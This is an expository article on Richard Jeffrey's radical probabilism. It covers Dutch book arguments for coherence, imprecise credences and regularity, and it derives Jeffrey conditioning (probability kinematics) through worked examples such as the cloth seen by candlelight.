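# Richard Jeffrey's subjective Bayesianism and Jeffrey conditioning

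## Why did Jeffrey want probabilities without certainties?

Richard Jeffrey (1926–2002) was an American philosopher of probability and decision who spent most of his career at Princeton. He worked in the subjective Bayesian tradition, which treats a probability as a person's degree of confidence and the mathematics of probability as a kind of logic for such degrees. Most Bayesians describe learning as becoming certain of some evidence and then adjusting every other opinion to fit. Jeffrey held that people often learn without becoming certain of anything, and his best-known contribution is a rule for changing one's mind in such cases, now called Jeffrey conditioning. He called his wider view, that opinions can rest entirely on judgments of probability without any underlying certainties, *radical probabilism*.

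### Credence and the ordinary rule

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a proposition, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Jeffrey (2004), in his last book, *Subjective Probability*, introduced the idea through prices. Suppose a ticket pays $10 if there was once life on Mars and nothing if there was not. Someone who thinks $1 is exactly the right price, with no advantage to buyer or seller, has a credence of 0.1 in past life on Mars. If the same person thinks one cent is the right price for a ticket that pays $10 on past *intelligent* life there, their credence in that is 0.001. Jeffrey did not assume that everyone has exact prices in mind for such tickets, but any prices a person does have should be consistent. Intelligent life is a kind of life, so the second ticket cannot be worth more than the first.

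Credences fit together when they obey the three axioms of probability. No credence is below 0. A proposition that is bound to be true, such as a truth of logic, has credence 1. If two propositions cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true equals the sum of their credences. Jeffrey illustrated the last axiom with an election in which exactly three of the candidates are sages. The credence that a sage will win must equal the sum of the credences that each of the three will win. A person whose credences at one time obey the axioms is *coherent*. The traditional defence of coherence is that an incoherent person will regard as fair a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens, known as a "Dutch book".

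Learning also requires conditional probabilities. The conditional probability of A given E, written p(A|E), is a person's probability for A on the supposition that E is true. In terms of tickets, it is the fair price of a $1 bet on A that is off, with the price refunded, if E turns out false. Whenever p(E) is above 0,

p(A|E) = p(A and E) / p(E).

Jeffrey regarded this equation as a law connecting two sorts of judgment, not as a definition. A person can judge that a coin would have an even chance of landing heads if tossed, without having any opinion about whether anyone will toss it.

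*Conditionalization* is the ordinary Bayesian rule for learning. Under this rule, a person who becomes certain of E, and of nothing more, should set q(A) = p(A|E) for every proposition A, where p is the person's credences before the experience (the prior) and q is their credences after it (the posterior).

An example from Jeffrey's book illustrates the rule. Someone is about to draw a ball blindly from one of two urns, and the odds are 2 to 1 that it will be urn 2. Three quarters of the balls in urn 1 are black, and half of those in urn 2. The prior credence in a black ball is therefore (3/4 × 1/3) + (1/2 × 2/3) = 1/4 + 1/3 = 7/12. The ball drawn is plainly black. Urn 1 contributed 1/4 to the prior credence of 7/12, so the new credence that the ball came from urn 1 is 1/4 divided by 7/12. That is 3/7, or about 0.43, up from 0.33 before the draw.

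### Must something be certain?

The person in this example ends with a credence of 1 that the ball is black. Conditionalizing on a proposition always makes it certain, since p(E|E) is 1. It also stays certain, because conditionalizing on something else later cannot lower a credence of 1. If that credence is taken literally, the person should now be willing to pay a full $10 for a ticket that pays $10 if the ball is black, and to stake a house on it to win a penny. Certainty is a harmless exaggeration for a ball seen in good light, but it misdescribes people's state of mind about much of what they see, hear and remember.

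Some philosophers nevertheless thought certainty indispensable. C. I. Lewis, an American philosopher of knowledge, wrote in 1946, "If anything is to be probable, then something must be certain." The reasoning can be reconstructed from how conditional probability works. A conditional probability tells a person how far to believe A supposing E, so to form an actual opinion about A, the person also needs an opinion about E. If E is only probable, one can ask what evidence makes it probable, then ask the same about that evidence, and the questions stop only at something certain. Lewis located the stopping point in sense experience, as Hájek (2004) explains in *In Memory of Richard Jeffrey*. On a view of this kind, a person can be wrong about whether there is an apple on the table but not about how things look. According to James Joyce's biographical article *Jeffrey, Richard Carl*, Jeffrey often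 quoted the dictum as a foil for his own position.

Frank Ramsey, the Cambridge mathematician and philosopher, had already given a counterexample to John Maynard Keynes's view of probability. Keynes held that probability is an objective relation between propositions, and that the rational degree of belief in a proposition depends on how it relates to what one knows for certain. Ramsey described the case where "I think I perceive or remember something but am not sure". Such an experience seems to give some ground for believing the thing, although Ramsey knows nothing for certain on which the belief could rest. Jeffrey quotes the example with approval in *Bayesianism with a Human Face* (1983).

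Joyce gives the example of a drinker who is 0.95 confident that a glass holds lager. After one sip, the drinker's confidence in lager falls to 0.45, and their confidence that the barman has poured ale is now 0.55. The sip was informative enough to change these opinions a lot, but it left the drinker certain of neither lager nor ale.

A follower of C. I. Lewis would reply that the drinker did become certain of something, namely that the beer tasted a particular way, and that the new opinion about ale comes from conditionalizing on that. If this reply works in general, uncertain learning is just ordinary conditionalization on evidence that our description of the case omits.

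### The voice on the record

Jeffrey's favourite reply was an example he credited to the statisticians Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell, who published it in 1982. A listener is about to hear a recording of someone reading Shakespeare. She is sure the reader is either Laurence Olivier or John Gielgud but has no idea which, so her credence in each is about 0.5. After she hears the recording, her credence that it is Gielgud rises to about 0.9.

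Definite features of the sound made her think the voice was Gielgud's, and made her right to think so. Yet she cannot describe those features in any sentence that she now fully believes. She could not even pick out the right sentence if somebody else wrote it down, because it would be immensely long. Jeffrey suspected that people wrongly infer from the existence of definite evidence that there must be a sentence expressing it. But the senses, he wrote, are "not telegraph lines" along which the world transmits sentences for us to condition upon. It would be good to be able to say what gave Gielgud away, but few people could, and this inability does not make them irrational or deprive them of a good reason for their opinion. People recognize friends' faces and handwriting in the same way, and familiar foods by look, smell and weight.

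One suggestion for saving conditionalization is that the listener should conditionalize on every proposition of which she has newly become certain, such as that the reader paused before the last line and that the record crackled. Jeffrey replied that these propositions leave out too much. If they do not favour Gielgud over Olivier, conditionalizing on them leaves her probability for Gielgud at 0.5, and the move to 0.9 came from the part of the experience that she could not put into words.

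A follower of C. I. Lewis would instead suggest using the sentence "it sounded like Gielgud to me", which she can state and may be certain of. But the sentence covers a faint resemblance as well as an unmistakable one, and no single credence that it was Gielgud suits both. The sharper sentence "it sounded like Gielgud to just the degree that makes me 0.9 confident" reports her new opinion, which doesn't help her work out what that opinion should be.

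David Lewis (no relation to C. I. Lewis) insisted that an *ideally* rational agent can always express the content of an experience as a single proposition, learned with certainty. Hájek grants that this may be so but answers that human learning need not be so decisive. If David Lewis was right, the example of the record shows that human listeners need a rule that a perfect reasoner could do without, and C. I. Lewis's dictum might still hold for the perfect reasoner. The example is strong evidence about people but weaker evidence about what knowledge as such requires, and Jeffrey's larger claim needs more than this one case.

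The review of *Subjective Probability* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews distinguishes two assumptions of ordinary conditionalization that Jeffrey wanted to relax. The first is that all learning ends in certainty, and the second is that some statement available to the learner always expresses exactly what she learned. Ramsey's example of hesitant perception mainly challenges the first assumption, and the example of the voice on the record mainly challenges the second.

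Jeffrey still accepted conditionalization when two conditions are met. After some experience, a person must be certain of E, so that q(E) = 1, and the experience must not have changed any probability conditional on E, so that q(A|E) = p(A|E) for every A. Since E is certain, q(A) = q(A|E), and therefore q(A) = p(A|E). The rule follows from coherence when both conditions are met and does not hold otherwise. The listener has no suitable E, but she does have new credences in two alternatives, 0.1 for Olivier and 0.9 for Gielgud. Jeffrey conditioning extends these to her other opinions by averaging her old conditional probabilities, with the new credences as weights.

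### Radical probabilism

Jeffrey concluded from cases like these that "in principle, all knowledge might be merely probable", as he put it in 1988 (quoted by Joyce). In a presidential address ten years later, he used the phrase "probabilities all the way down to the roots". In the *Preface* (1992) to his collected essays, *Probability and the Art of Judgment*, he says that judgments of probability need no foundation, whereas the usual Bayesian would "root them in certainties".

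The words "in principle" and "might" matter because Jeffrey did not deny that people are sometimes certain, and on Hájek's account truths of logic and mathematics are exempt. The claim is that a body of opinion does not need certainties about the world to be respectable. This fits well with Rudolf Carnap's principle of regularity, on which a rational person gives probability 0 only to contradictions. Anyone who conditionalizes on an ordinary factual proposition violates that principle, because the probability of its negation drops to 0.

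Richard Bradley's *Radical probabilism and Bayesian conditioning* describes Jeffrey's radical probabilism as denying both that only learned certainties can justify a change of belief and that there is any ideal, unbiased starting point for learning about the world. Jeffrey saw probability theory as a logic. In the *Preface* to an online collection of his chapters, Jeffrey (1999) wrote that it helps people spot inconsistencies in the opinions they are thinking of adopting, but does not make up their minds for them or grade the consistent opinions as more or less reasonable. He thought people make those judgments by standards they have drawn from experience of what works.

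Jeffrey's rule answers only part of C. I. Lewis's argument. Bogen (2017), in *Notes to Theory and Observation in Science*, credits Jeffrey with showing how to do what Lewis thought impossible, and Jeffrey did show that opinions can be adjusted coherently on evidence that is itself less than certain. But the rule doesn't settle the regress. Lewis can still ask what entitles the listener to 0.9 rather than 0.7, because the rule takes that number as given. Carnap raised much the same objection.

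### From Carnap's classroom to the last book

Jeffrey came to these questions through philosophers he later disagreed with. He entered Boston University at sixteen, read Carnap's *Philosophy and Logical Syntax*, and became what he called "a teenage logical positivist". The logical positivists wanted to ground knowledge in observation and logic, and Carnap, who had left Europe for Chicago, was then trying to build a logic of inductive reasoning. After two years in the US Navy, Jeffrey studied with him and took an MA in 1952. He designed computers at MIT for a time, then wrote his doctoral thesis, *Contributions to the Theory of Inductive Probability* (1957), at Princeton under Carl Hempel, another émigré from the same movement. In his *Curriculum Vitae*, Jeffrey wrote that his view of probability "grew out of" this training.

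*The Logic of Decision* (1965) is mainly a theory of rational choice, but its eleventh chapter considers what to do when no proposition has become certain. In *Probable Knowledge* (1968), Jeffrey brought the issue to epistemology. Knowledge is sure, he wrote, and there seems to be little we can be sure of. He argued that the concept of belief should therefore take over the role philosophers usually assign to knowledge. His 1992 essay collection gathered thirty-five years of papers under the heading of radical probabilism, and *Subjective Probability* appeared posthumously in 2004.

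Jeffrey took from Ramsey the idea that the belief worth measuring is belief as a basis of action, along with the remark about uncertain perception. Like Bruno de Finetti, the Italian mathematician who did most to revive subjective probability, he held that probabilities are personal judgments that must be coherent. In 1954 the American statistician Leonard Savage derived credences from a person's preferences, using axioms that yield exactly one probability function. In Jeffrey's theory, by contrast, even a complete ranking of preferences usually fits many probability functions. Carnap, Jeffrey's teacher, had hoped that logic would single out the right probabilities to hold before any evidence came in, but Jeffrey stopped following him on that point.

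## What does coherence require of a prior?

After Jeffrey departed from Carnap's view, coherence was the only formal test left for a prior. It applies equally to any credences a person holds at one time. The usual justification for it is the Dutch book argument, which derives the axioms of probability from the prices people set on bets.

### Three tickets

Suppose A and B exclude each other, like the victories of two candidates for one seat. Someone thinks $0.40 is the right price for a ticket that pays $1 if A is true, $0.30 for a similar ticket on B, and $0.80 for a ticket that pays $1 if either is true. At those prices this person is equally willing to buy or sell. They buy the ticket on "A or B" for $0.80 and sell the other two for $0.70, so they start $0.10 down, and they stay there:

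| Outcome | Collected on "A or B" | Paid out on A and B | Final position |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is true | $1 | $1 | −$0.10 |
| B is true | $1 | $1 | −$0.10 |
| Neither is true | $0 | $0 | −$0.10 |

If their price for "A or B" had been $0.60, the same trades in reverse would have cost them $0.10. Only $0.70, the sum of the separate prices, avoids both losses. Repeating such trades can make the losses grow. Skyrms, in *Coherence*, imagined a bookmaker who values a contract on each of two horses at one ounce of gold and a contract on "one or the other" at four ounces. A customer with two ounces buys both single contracts, sells them back together as the combined contract for four ounces, and then repeats the trades at twice the scale.

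The other two axioms are simpler. Hájek's *Dutch Book Arguments* points out that a person with a negative price for a ticket would pay someone to take it and could never get the money back. A person who sells a ticket on a logical truth for $0.90 must later pay out $1.

The same method ties conditional probabilities to unconditional ones, as Jeffrey showed with an argument from de Finetti. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.5 in D and 0.6 in H given D. They will pay $0.60 for a bet that pays $1 if D and H are both true and refunds the $0.60 if D is false. They could get the same payoffs from two tickets, one that pays $1 if D and H are both true and another that pays $0.60 if D is false. The second ticket is worth $0.30 to them, so the first must also be worth $0.30, which is 0.6 × 0.5. If they price the first at $0.20, they are willing to pay $0.60 for the conditional bet while selling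 the equivalent pair of tickets for $0.50. This argument covers only credences held at one time. Whether a Dutch book can also be made against someone because of how they change their credences is a separate question.

The Dutch book argument also needs a converse, that nobody can make a Dutch book out of bets at coherent prices. If coherent people were open to a sure loss too, the threat of one would be no reason to be coherent. Hájek compares this to warning someone that they will die if they break a rule, when those who keep it die too. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse in 1955.

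If the price of "A or B" is $0.70, every purchase or sale at the three prices has an average gain of zero when weighted by the person's own credences. For instance, the ticket on A costs $0.40 and pays $1 if A is true, which the person believes to degree 0.4. Averages add, so any finite collection of these trades also has an average gain of zero. A collection that lost money in every possible case would have a negative average gain, so no such collection exists.

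### What the bets are for

If A and B can't both be true, a ticket on "A or B" pays the same in every case as a pair of tickets, one on A and one on B. A person who values the ticket and the pair differently values the same thing in two ways, depending on how it is described. Jeffrey did not think that incoherent people were in danger from clever bookmakers. Talk of being fleeced, he wrote, is "just a way of dramatizing the inconsistency" of the prices.

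Jeffrey credited this reading of Ramsey to Skyrms. Ramsey objected that the choice of someone who breaks the laws of probability "would depend on the precise form" of the offer. He added only afterwards that a cunning bettor could exploit such a person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* notes that Ramsey mentioned the Dutch book only in passing, and that philosophers have since argued about what he meant to prove with it.

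The literal version of the argument is weak. Henry Kyburg, an American philosopher who opposed the subjective theory, objected in a 1978 paper that a sensible person will refuse a set of bets that is bound to lose, whatever their credences are. Spotting the loss takes only arithmetic, and most people will never meet such a bettor. Even a real threat of loss wouldn't show that incoherent opinions are flawed. Hájek cites David Christensen's comparison to a Bayesian police force that tortures people for incoherent opinions. Such a force would make incoherence imprudent, but it wouldn't show that anything was wrong with the opinions themselves. Jeffrey's reading avoids these objections because it doesn't predict that anyone will lose money.

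### Do the values of bets add up?

Kyburg's other main objection does apply to Jeffrey's reading. The person with the three tickets could say that they value the *pair* of tickets on A and B at $0.80, the same as the single ticket on "A or B". They would then give one thing the same value under both descriptions, while denying that the pair is worth the sum of its parts. Jeffrey moved without comment from the sum of the separate values to the value of the tickets together, and Hájek calls the assumption behind that step the "package principle".

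The principle fails for many ordinary goods. A sow and a boar may be worth more together than separately. If two bets each pay half a bus fare, neither is much use without the other. *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, by Brad Armendt, traces the objection to Kyburg's paper and notes its prominence in later work by Frederic Schick. Armendt did not claim that the Dutch book argument compels everyone to accept its conclusion, but thought it had more value than most of its critics allowed.

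Skyrms answered that these examples concern money and livestock, whereas the argument should concern utility, a numerical measure of how much a person values an outcome. If the tickets pay in units of utility, and combining two bets means adding their utilities in each possible case, then those utilities already include the extra value of completing a bus fare. Skyrms thought that using such cases against additivity was rather like doubting arithmetic because water and alcohol shrink slightly when mixed.

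With that change, additivity follows from two assumptions: a bet that pays the same amount in every case is worth that amount, and replacing part of a combination with something of equal value doesn't change the combination's value. The ticket on A is worth a sure 0.40 and the ticket on B a sure 0.30. Replacing both turns the pair into a sure 0.70, so the pair must be worth 0.70. Anyone who still values it at 0.80 has to reject the second assumption.

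For people willing to reject it, Skyrms adapted a single-bet argument from the decision theorist Howard Raiffa. Suppose someone prices a ticket on rain and a ticket on no rain at 0.60 each. They are then offered a bet that pays 1 if a fair coin lands heads and it rains, or if the coin lands tails and it stays dry. The bet gives an even chance of 1 whether or not it rains, so it is worth 0.50. But once the coin lands, the bet becomes one of the two tickets, so it is also worth 0.60 to them. The person has valued one bet in two ways, which is what Jeffrey objected to.

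The reply raises a problem because, as Hájek observes, utilities are usually defined through a theorem that derives both utilities and probabilities from a person's preferences. If the theorem already shows that people with reasonable preferences have coherent credences, the bets add little to it. Skyrms accepted much of this and concluded that any deep criticism of the Dutch book argument must also challenge utility theory. The problem is less serious for Jeffrey than for most, because his own decision theory begins with preferences.

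Infinite collections of bets are a harder case. Jeffrey wanted additivity to hold even when a proposition can be true in infinitely many ways. Suppose an election has infinitely many wise candidates, and your credences that the first, second and third will win are 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. Your credence that a wise candidate will win would then have to be 1/2. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne have shown that infinitely many choices, each good by itself, can add up to a bad result. In one of their examples, which Hájek retells, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and will expel Eve from the Garden only if she eats infinitely many of them. Eating any one piece is better for her than leaving it, but eating them all is a disaster. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne concluded that a perfectly rational person can still be open to an infinite Dutch book. De Finetti accepted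 only finite additivity, which is the safer position if we judge by the bets alone.

### From credence to price

More recent critics have attacked the assumption that a person with a credence of 0.6 will pay up to $0.60 for a $1 ticket. Pettigrew (2018), in *On the Expected Utility Objection to the Dutch Book Argument for Probabilism*, discusses a version of this objection that began with Brian Hedden's work. Suppose again that someone has a credence of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain, and chooses bets by expected gain. Buying a ticket on rain at price x offers a gain of 1 − x with weight 0.6 and a loss of x with weight 0.6. The total is 0.6 − 1.2x, which is positive only when x is below 0.5. The same is true of a ticket on no rain, so this person will pay at most $1 for both tickets, which are sure to return $1. The credences are incoherent, yet nobody can exploit this person.

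One of Pettigrew's replies is that rationality permits a person to pay any price that either method allows. But this person may then still pay $0.60 for each ticket and is again sure to lose money. *Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning* (2019) offers less hope, arguing that any link between credences and bets strong enough for bad bets to discredit the credences behind them is too strong to be believable.

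How much this objection weakens Jeffrey's position depends on what a credence is. If it is a feeling of confidence, separate from choice, a person could have 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain and still bet sensibly. But Jeffrey holds that credences show in prices and choices. On that view, someone who values each ticket at $0.50 has a credence of 0.5 in each proposition, whatever they report about their feelings. The objection then fails, but coherence becomes a constraint on a person's valuations and implies less about their inner confidence.

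### Probability as a kind of logic

If the bets only illustrate coherence, the underlying claim is that coherence is a form of consistency. Ramsey treated the theory of personal probability as a branch of logic, as did de Finetti at various times. Howson (2012), in *Modelling uncertain inference*, accepted much of Kyburg's criticism of the Dutch book argument but held that this logical interpretation is less vulnerable to that criticism.

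It is inconsistent to believe that every candidate is honest, that Smith is a candidate, and that Smith is dishonest, but deductive logic doesn't determine which of these beliefs to drop. Similarly, the person whose prices are $0.40, $0.30 and $0.80 could lower the third price or raise one of the others, and the axioms don't determine which change to make.

The comparison is imperfect, since inconsistent beliefs cannot all be true, while a credence of 0.4 is neither true nor false. Incoherent credences instead value the same thing differently under two descriptions, which is a conflict only for someone who ought to recognize that the descriptions are equivalent. People often miss such equivalences in their ordinary beliefs. Skyrms answers that the equivalence of the two bets follows from elementary logic alone, and does not depend on facts that a person might reasonably not know, such as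 that water is H2O. Hájek uses the water example to show that some bets are bound to lose without being irrational. Still, Skyrms's standard treats every failure to notice a logical truth as incoherence, so it suits an ideal reasoner better than a human being.

In *Radical Probabilism Revisited* (2006), Zynda examined Jeffrey's idea of consistency and argued that Jeffrey's view as a whole can meet two challenges. The first is that probabilities cannot be subjective if some probability judgments are better than others, which is a question about reasonableness rather than coherence. The second is that a decision theory built on consistency alone offers no guidance. The comparison with logic helps Jeffrey here, because a proof also requires people to change their minds without determining what they should believe.

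### What the axioms leave open

Jeffrey stated the parallel between coherence and logical consistency as a pair of theorems. By Lindenbaum's lemma in deductive logic, an assignment of "true" and "false" to some sentences of a language is consistent exactly when it can be extended, without contradiction, to all of them. By what Jeffrey called de Finetti's lemma, numbers assigned to some sentences are coherent exactly when they can be extended to a probability function on the whole language. A person can therefore have coherent credences in a few sentences without having credences in the rest.

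De Finetti also described how much freedom remains in the gaps. Given coherent credences in finitely many propositions, the probability of any further proposition is either fixed or free to take any value in some interval. Jeffrey's example has credences of 0.3 in A and 0.8 in B. The credence in "not A" must be 0.7. The credence in "A and B", which we can call x, can vary, and it determines everything else:

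| | B true | B false |
|---|---|---|
| **A true** | x | 0.3 − x |
| **A false** | 0.8 − x | x − 0.1 |

None of these entries can be negative, so x must lie between 0.1 and 0.3. At 0.3, A never happens without B. At 0.1, the two overlap as little as possible. Multiplying 0.3 by 0.8 to get 0.24 is correct only for someone who judges A and B to be independent, and the axioms don't require that judgment.

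The choice of x also determines whether B is evidence for or against A. The conditional probability p(A|B) is x/0.8, which ranges from 0.125 to 0.375. Learning B should make the person less confident of A if x is below 0.24, and more confident if it is above 0.24. Two coherent people can therefore assign the same probabilities to A and to B but disagree about whether one is evidence for or against the other. If they discover that A and B are incompatible, x must be 0, and each of them must revise at least one of the probabilities they assigned to A and B.

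Jeffrey thought that statistics leave a similar gap. About 49 per cent of recorded births have been girls. We can define a category that covers girls born before 2101 and boys born from then on. Nobody has yet been born after 2100, so about 49 per cent of recorded births fall into this category too. Someone who sets credences equal to recorded frequencies will give 0.49 to the first child born in 2101 being a girl and 0.49 to that child belonging to the category. But the child will belong to the category if and only if it is a boy, so the two credences should sum to 1 rather than 0.98. Coherence rules out holding both, but relying on the frequency of girls takes a further judgment, even though everyone would make the same one.

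### People without exact opinions

Jeffrey thought that Savage's single probability function described almost nobody's beliefs, because people's preferences are incomplete. A person's choices might show only that they consider A and B equally probable, and C less probable than D. Jeffrey represented their beliefs by the set of all probability functions that satisfy those two conditions. He called such a set a *probasition*, by analogy with a proposition, which logicians often treat as the set of possible worlds where it is true. The philosopher Isaac Levi had proposed much the same representation and called it un-Bayesian, a label that Jeffrey rejected.

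Jeffrey did not mean the set to approximate an exact opinion hidden in the person's mind, and there need be no fact about which member is theirs. A set can still support definite conclusions. Suppose someone knows that a thumbtack landed point up on 6 of its last 20 tosses, but not on which ones, and thinks point up is equally likely on each of those tosses and the next. Their credences for the 20 tosses must add up to 6, the number they know landed point up, so their credence for each toss, including the next, is 0.3. Every function in the set agrees on this figure, while many other matters, such as whether one toss bears on another, remain undecided. The figure depends on the judgment that the tosses are equally likely to land point up, which someone who had watched six points up followed by fourteen points down might reject.

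When a person with such a set becomes certain of E, they conditionalize every function in it that gives E a positive probability. Jeffrey expected this usually to shrink the set, measuring its size by the largest difference between the probabilities that any two members give the same proposition. In the earlier example, the set does shrink when the person learns B. Beforehand, the functions that give A a probability of 0.3 and B a probability of 0.8 differ by as much as 0.4, on the proposition that A and B are either both true or both false. Afterwards they differ by at most 0.25. But the person's credence in A goes from exactly 0.3 to the range from 0.125 to 0.375. Statisticians call this effect *dilation*, and some critics regard it as a serious problem for imprecise credences, because learning something can leave a person with a vaguer opinion than before.

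The statistician I. J. Good complained that such sets of probability functions have artificially sharp edges, since some functions are wholly acceptable while very similar ones are wholly excluded. Jeffrey agreed that the sets are only a rough description. He was open to grading their members by how acceptable they are, but thought the plain set was enough for most purposes.

### May a credence be zero?

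Some Bayesians add Carnap's principle of regularity to the axioms, so that only impossible propositions may have credence 0. In *Is Strict Coherence Coherent?*, Hájek calls ordinary coherence together with regularity "strict coherence".

Regularity is a separate demand. Suppose someone gives credence 0 to a possible proposition, and so would sell a $1 ticket on it for nothing. They cannot gain by the sale, and they lose $1 if the proposition is true. *The Dutch Book Argument for Regularity* (2018) describes this as an "almost-Dutch Book". The seller has no sure loss, since they break even if the proposition is false. The seller also avoids the inconsistency that Jeffrey found in a Dutch book, because a credence of 0 doesn't lead them to value one thing in two ways.

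Jeffrey did not require regularity. In *Bayesianism with a Human Face* he wrote that subjectivism does not prohibit two-valued belief functions, which give every proposition either 0 or 1. In his last book he gave probability 0 to a point on the Earth's surface lying exactly on the equator, although a point certainly can lie there. The same book reserves 0 for propositions that are certainly false, so his usage was not quite uniform, but zeros like the one for the equator are hard to avoid. At most ten mutually exclusive propositions can each have a credence of 1/10 or more, at most a hundred can have 1/100 or more, and so on, so all those with positive credence fit on a single list. No list, even an infinite one, can contain every circle of latitude, so a person with an opinion about every circle must give most of them 0. For such a person, coherence rules out regularity unless credences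 can be infinitely small, which Jeffrey's real-numbered probabilities cannot be. Hájek likewise concludes that strict coherence is untenable.

The best argument for regularity is that neither conditionalization nor Jeffrey's rule can raise a credence of 0, since both reweight conditional probabilities that are themselves 0. A person who mistakenly gives 0 to a live scientific hypothesis will keep it at 0 for as long as they follow either rule. This is a good reason to be cautious about particular hypotheses, and it agrees with Jeffrey's dislike of unnecessary certainties, but it doesn't make a credence of 0 incoherent.

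## How does Jeffrey conditioning work?

After the Shakespeare recording, the listener has a credence of 0.9 that the reader was Gielgud and 0.1 that it was Olivier. Jeffrey considered the proposition that the reader, whoever he was, loved Vivien Leigh, the actress Olivier married. Before the record played, the listener thought this probable if the reader was Olivier and improbable if he was Gielgud. Hearing the voice changed neither of these conditional credences, so she can keep both and change only the weight she gives to each. If those conditional credences are 0.9 for Olivier and 0.1 for Gielgud, her credence that the reader loved Leigh was 0.5 beforehand and is now (0.1 × 0.9) + (0.9 × 0.1) = 0.18.

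Jeffrey conditioning is the general form of this calculation. It starts from a *partition*, a set of propositions E1, E2, ..., En of which exactly one is true. Each proposition in the set is a *cell*. An experience leads a person to new credences in the cells, q(E1), ..., q(En), which add up to 1. The rule uses these to calculate the person's new credence in every other proposition.

### The derivation and its converse

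Any proposition A divides into the cases "A and E1", "A and E2" and so on. If the new credences are coherent, they must therefore satisfy the law of total probability:

q(A) = q(E1) q(A|E1) + q(E2) q(A|E2) + ... + q(En) q(A|En).

Now suppose that the experience left every probability conditional on a cell as it was, so that q(A|Ei) = p(A|Ei) for every proposition A and every cell Ei. Jeffrey called this condition *rigidity*. Putting the old conditional probabilities in place of the new ones gives Jeffrey's rule:

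q(A) = q(E1) p(A|E1) + q(E2) p(A|E2) + ... + q(En) p(A|En).

Jeffrey's formula also implies rigidity, so the two are equivalent. If a person's new credences satisfy the formula for every proposition, they satisfy it for "A and Ej", where Ej is any cell that now has a positive credence. The other cells are incompatible with Ej, so their terms are 0, which leaves q(A and Ej) = q(Ej) p(A|Ej). Dividing both sides by q(Ej) gives q(A|Ej) = p(A|Ej), which is rigidity.

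Jeffrey remarked that anyone can verify this on the back of an envelope, and he concluded that the rule needs no further justification. If rigidity holds, a person who departs from the formula has incoherent credences after the experience, and if it fails, the formula gives the wrong answer. The proof assumes only that p and q are each coherent. It does not show that a person ought to keep the old conditional probabilities, which must be judged case by case. Arguments that updating in any other way is irrational need further premises.

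The rule's older name, *probability kinematics*, comes from the study of mechanisms. In kinematics, engineers treat rods and gears as rigid, so that a movement at one end passes to the other without distortion. In his chapter *Decision*, Jeffrey explains that the conditional probabilities act as the rods, passing a change in the credences of the cells to all the person's other opinions. Real rods bend under a heavy enough load, and Jeffrey compared the limits of rigidity to the load limits of bridges.

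The formula also needs a value for each p(A|Ei). This is normally the ratio p(A and Ei)/p(Ei), which is undefined when p(Ei) is 0. Dietrich, List and Bradley (2014), in *A Unified Characterization of Belief-Revision Rules*, therefore apply the rule only when every cell that began with a credence of 0 stays at 0, so the terms for those cells can be left out of the sum.

### The cloth by candlelight

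The best-known example comes from *The Logic of Decision*. Someone examines a piece of cloth by candlelight. It looks green, but in that light it might be blue, or even violet. The person thinks the cloth is much more likely to sell if it is violet. Seeing the cloth changes their credences in the three colours but not their credence in a sale given each colour.

| Colour | Credence before | Credence after | Sale, given this colour | Colour and sale, before | Colour and sale, after |
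|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| Blue | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Violet | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | | 0.56 | 0.42 |

The credence in a sale falls from 0.56 to 0.42, because violet, the colour most likely to sell, is now very improbable. If the person had taken the cloth outside and become certain that it was green, the credence in a sale would have been 0.40. The extra 0.02 comes from the remaining 0.05 credence in violet.

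Rigidity holds fixed only the probabilities conditional on the cells. The credence in a sale given green stays at 0.40, but the credence in green given a sale rises from 0.12/0.56, or about 0.21, to 0.28/0.42, or about 0.67. It has to rise, because evidence that the cloth is green is also a reason to expect that the cloth is green if it sells.

Rigidity must also hold for *every* proposition. In the example, green and blue cloth are equally likely to sell, so someone interested only in the sale might use two cells, "violet" and "not violet". This still gives the right credence in a sale, (0.95 × 0.40) + (0.05 × 0.80) = 0.42, but it gives the wrong credence in green. Green had half of the credence in "not violet" beforehand, so the rule would now assign it half of 0.95, which is 0.475, while the person's actual credence in green is 0.70. Rigidity fails for the two-cell partition because the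 candlelight changed the balance between green and blue.

Conditionalization is the special case in which one cell receives a credence of 1. If the partition consists of E and its negation, setting q(E) = 1 removes the second term from the formula and leaves q(A) = p(A|E). The result is the same with more cells, as when daylight settles that the cloth is green. Jeffrey's rule is an average of the credences in A that the person would have if they conditionalized on each cell, weighted by their new credences in the cells.

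Jeffrey's chapter *Probability* applies this reading to a medical case. A pathologist examines tissue from a pancreatic tumour under a microscope and is sure that the tumour is an islet cell carcinoma, a ductal cell carcinoma or benign. After the examination, her credences in these diagnoses are 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2. Her credences in five-year survival given each diagnosis are 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, and the examination doesn't change them. Her new credence in survival is therefore (0.4 × 1/3) + (0.6 × 1/6) + (0.9 × 1/2), or about 0.683.

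The example omits how probable she thought each diagnosis was before she looked, and the calculation doesn't require it. She may have had no definite opinion. Jeffrey regarded conditional probabilities as judgments in their own right, so she can have a view about a patient's chances *if* the tumour is benign without having a view about how likely it is to be benign.

### One factor for each cell

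We can also describe a Jeffrey update in terms of the most specific possibilities, which philosophers call *worlds*. The cloth example has six, one for each combination of colour and outcome.

| World | Before | After | After divided by before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green, sells | 0.12 | 0.28 | 7/3 |
| Green, does not sell | 0.18 | 0.42 | 7/3 |
| Blue, sells | 0.12 | 0.10 | 5/6 |
| Blue, does not sell | 0.18 | 0.15 | 5/6 |
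| Violet, sells | 0.32 | 0.04 | 1/8 |
| Violet, does not sell | 0.08 | 0.01 | 1/8 |

A Jeffrey update from p to q multiplies every credence within a cell of the partition by the same number. The rule gives a world w in the cell Ei the new credence q(Ei) p(w|Ei), and since p(w|Ei) = p(w)/p(Ei), this equals p(w) times q(Ei)/p(Ei). Conversely, if q is a constant multiple of p throughout a cell, the constant cancels when we divide q(A and Ei) by q(Ei), so the probabilities conditional on that cell don't change. Rigidity is therefore equivalent to the ratio q/p being constant within each cell. So if two propositions both imply the same cell, the odds between them don't change.

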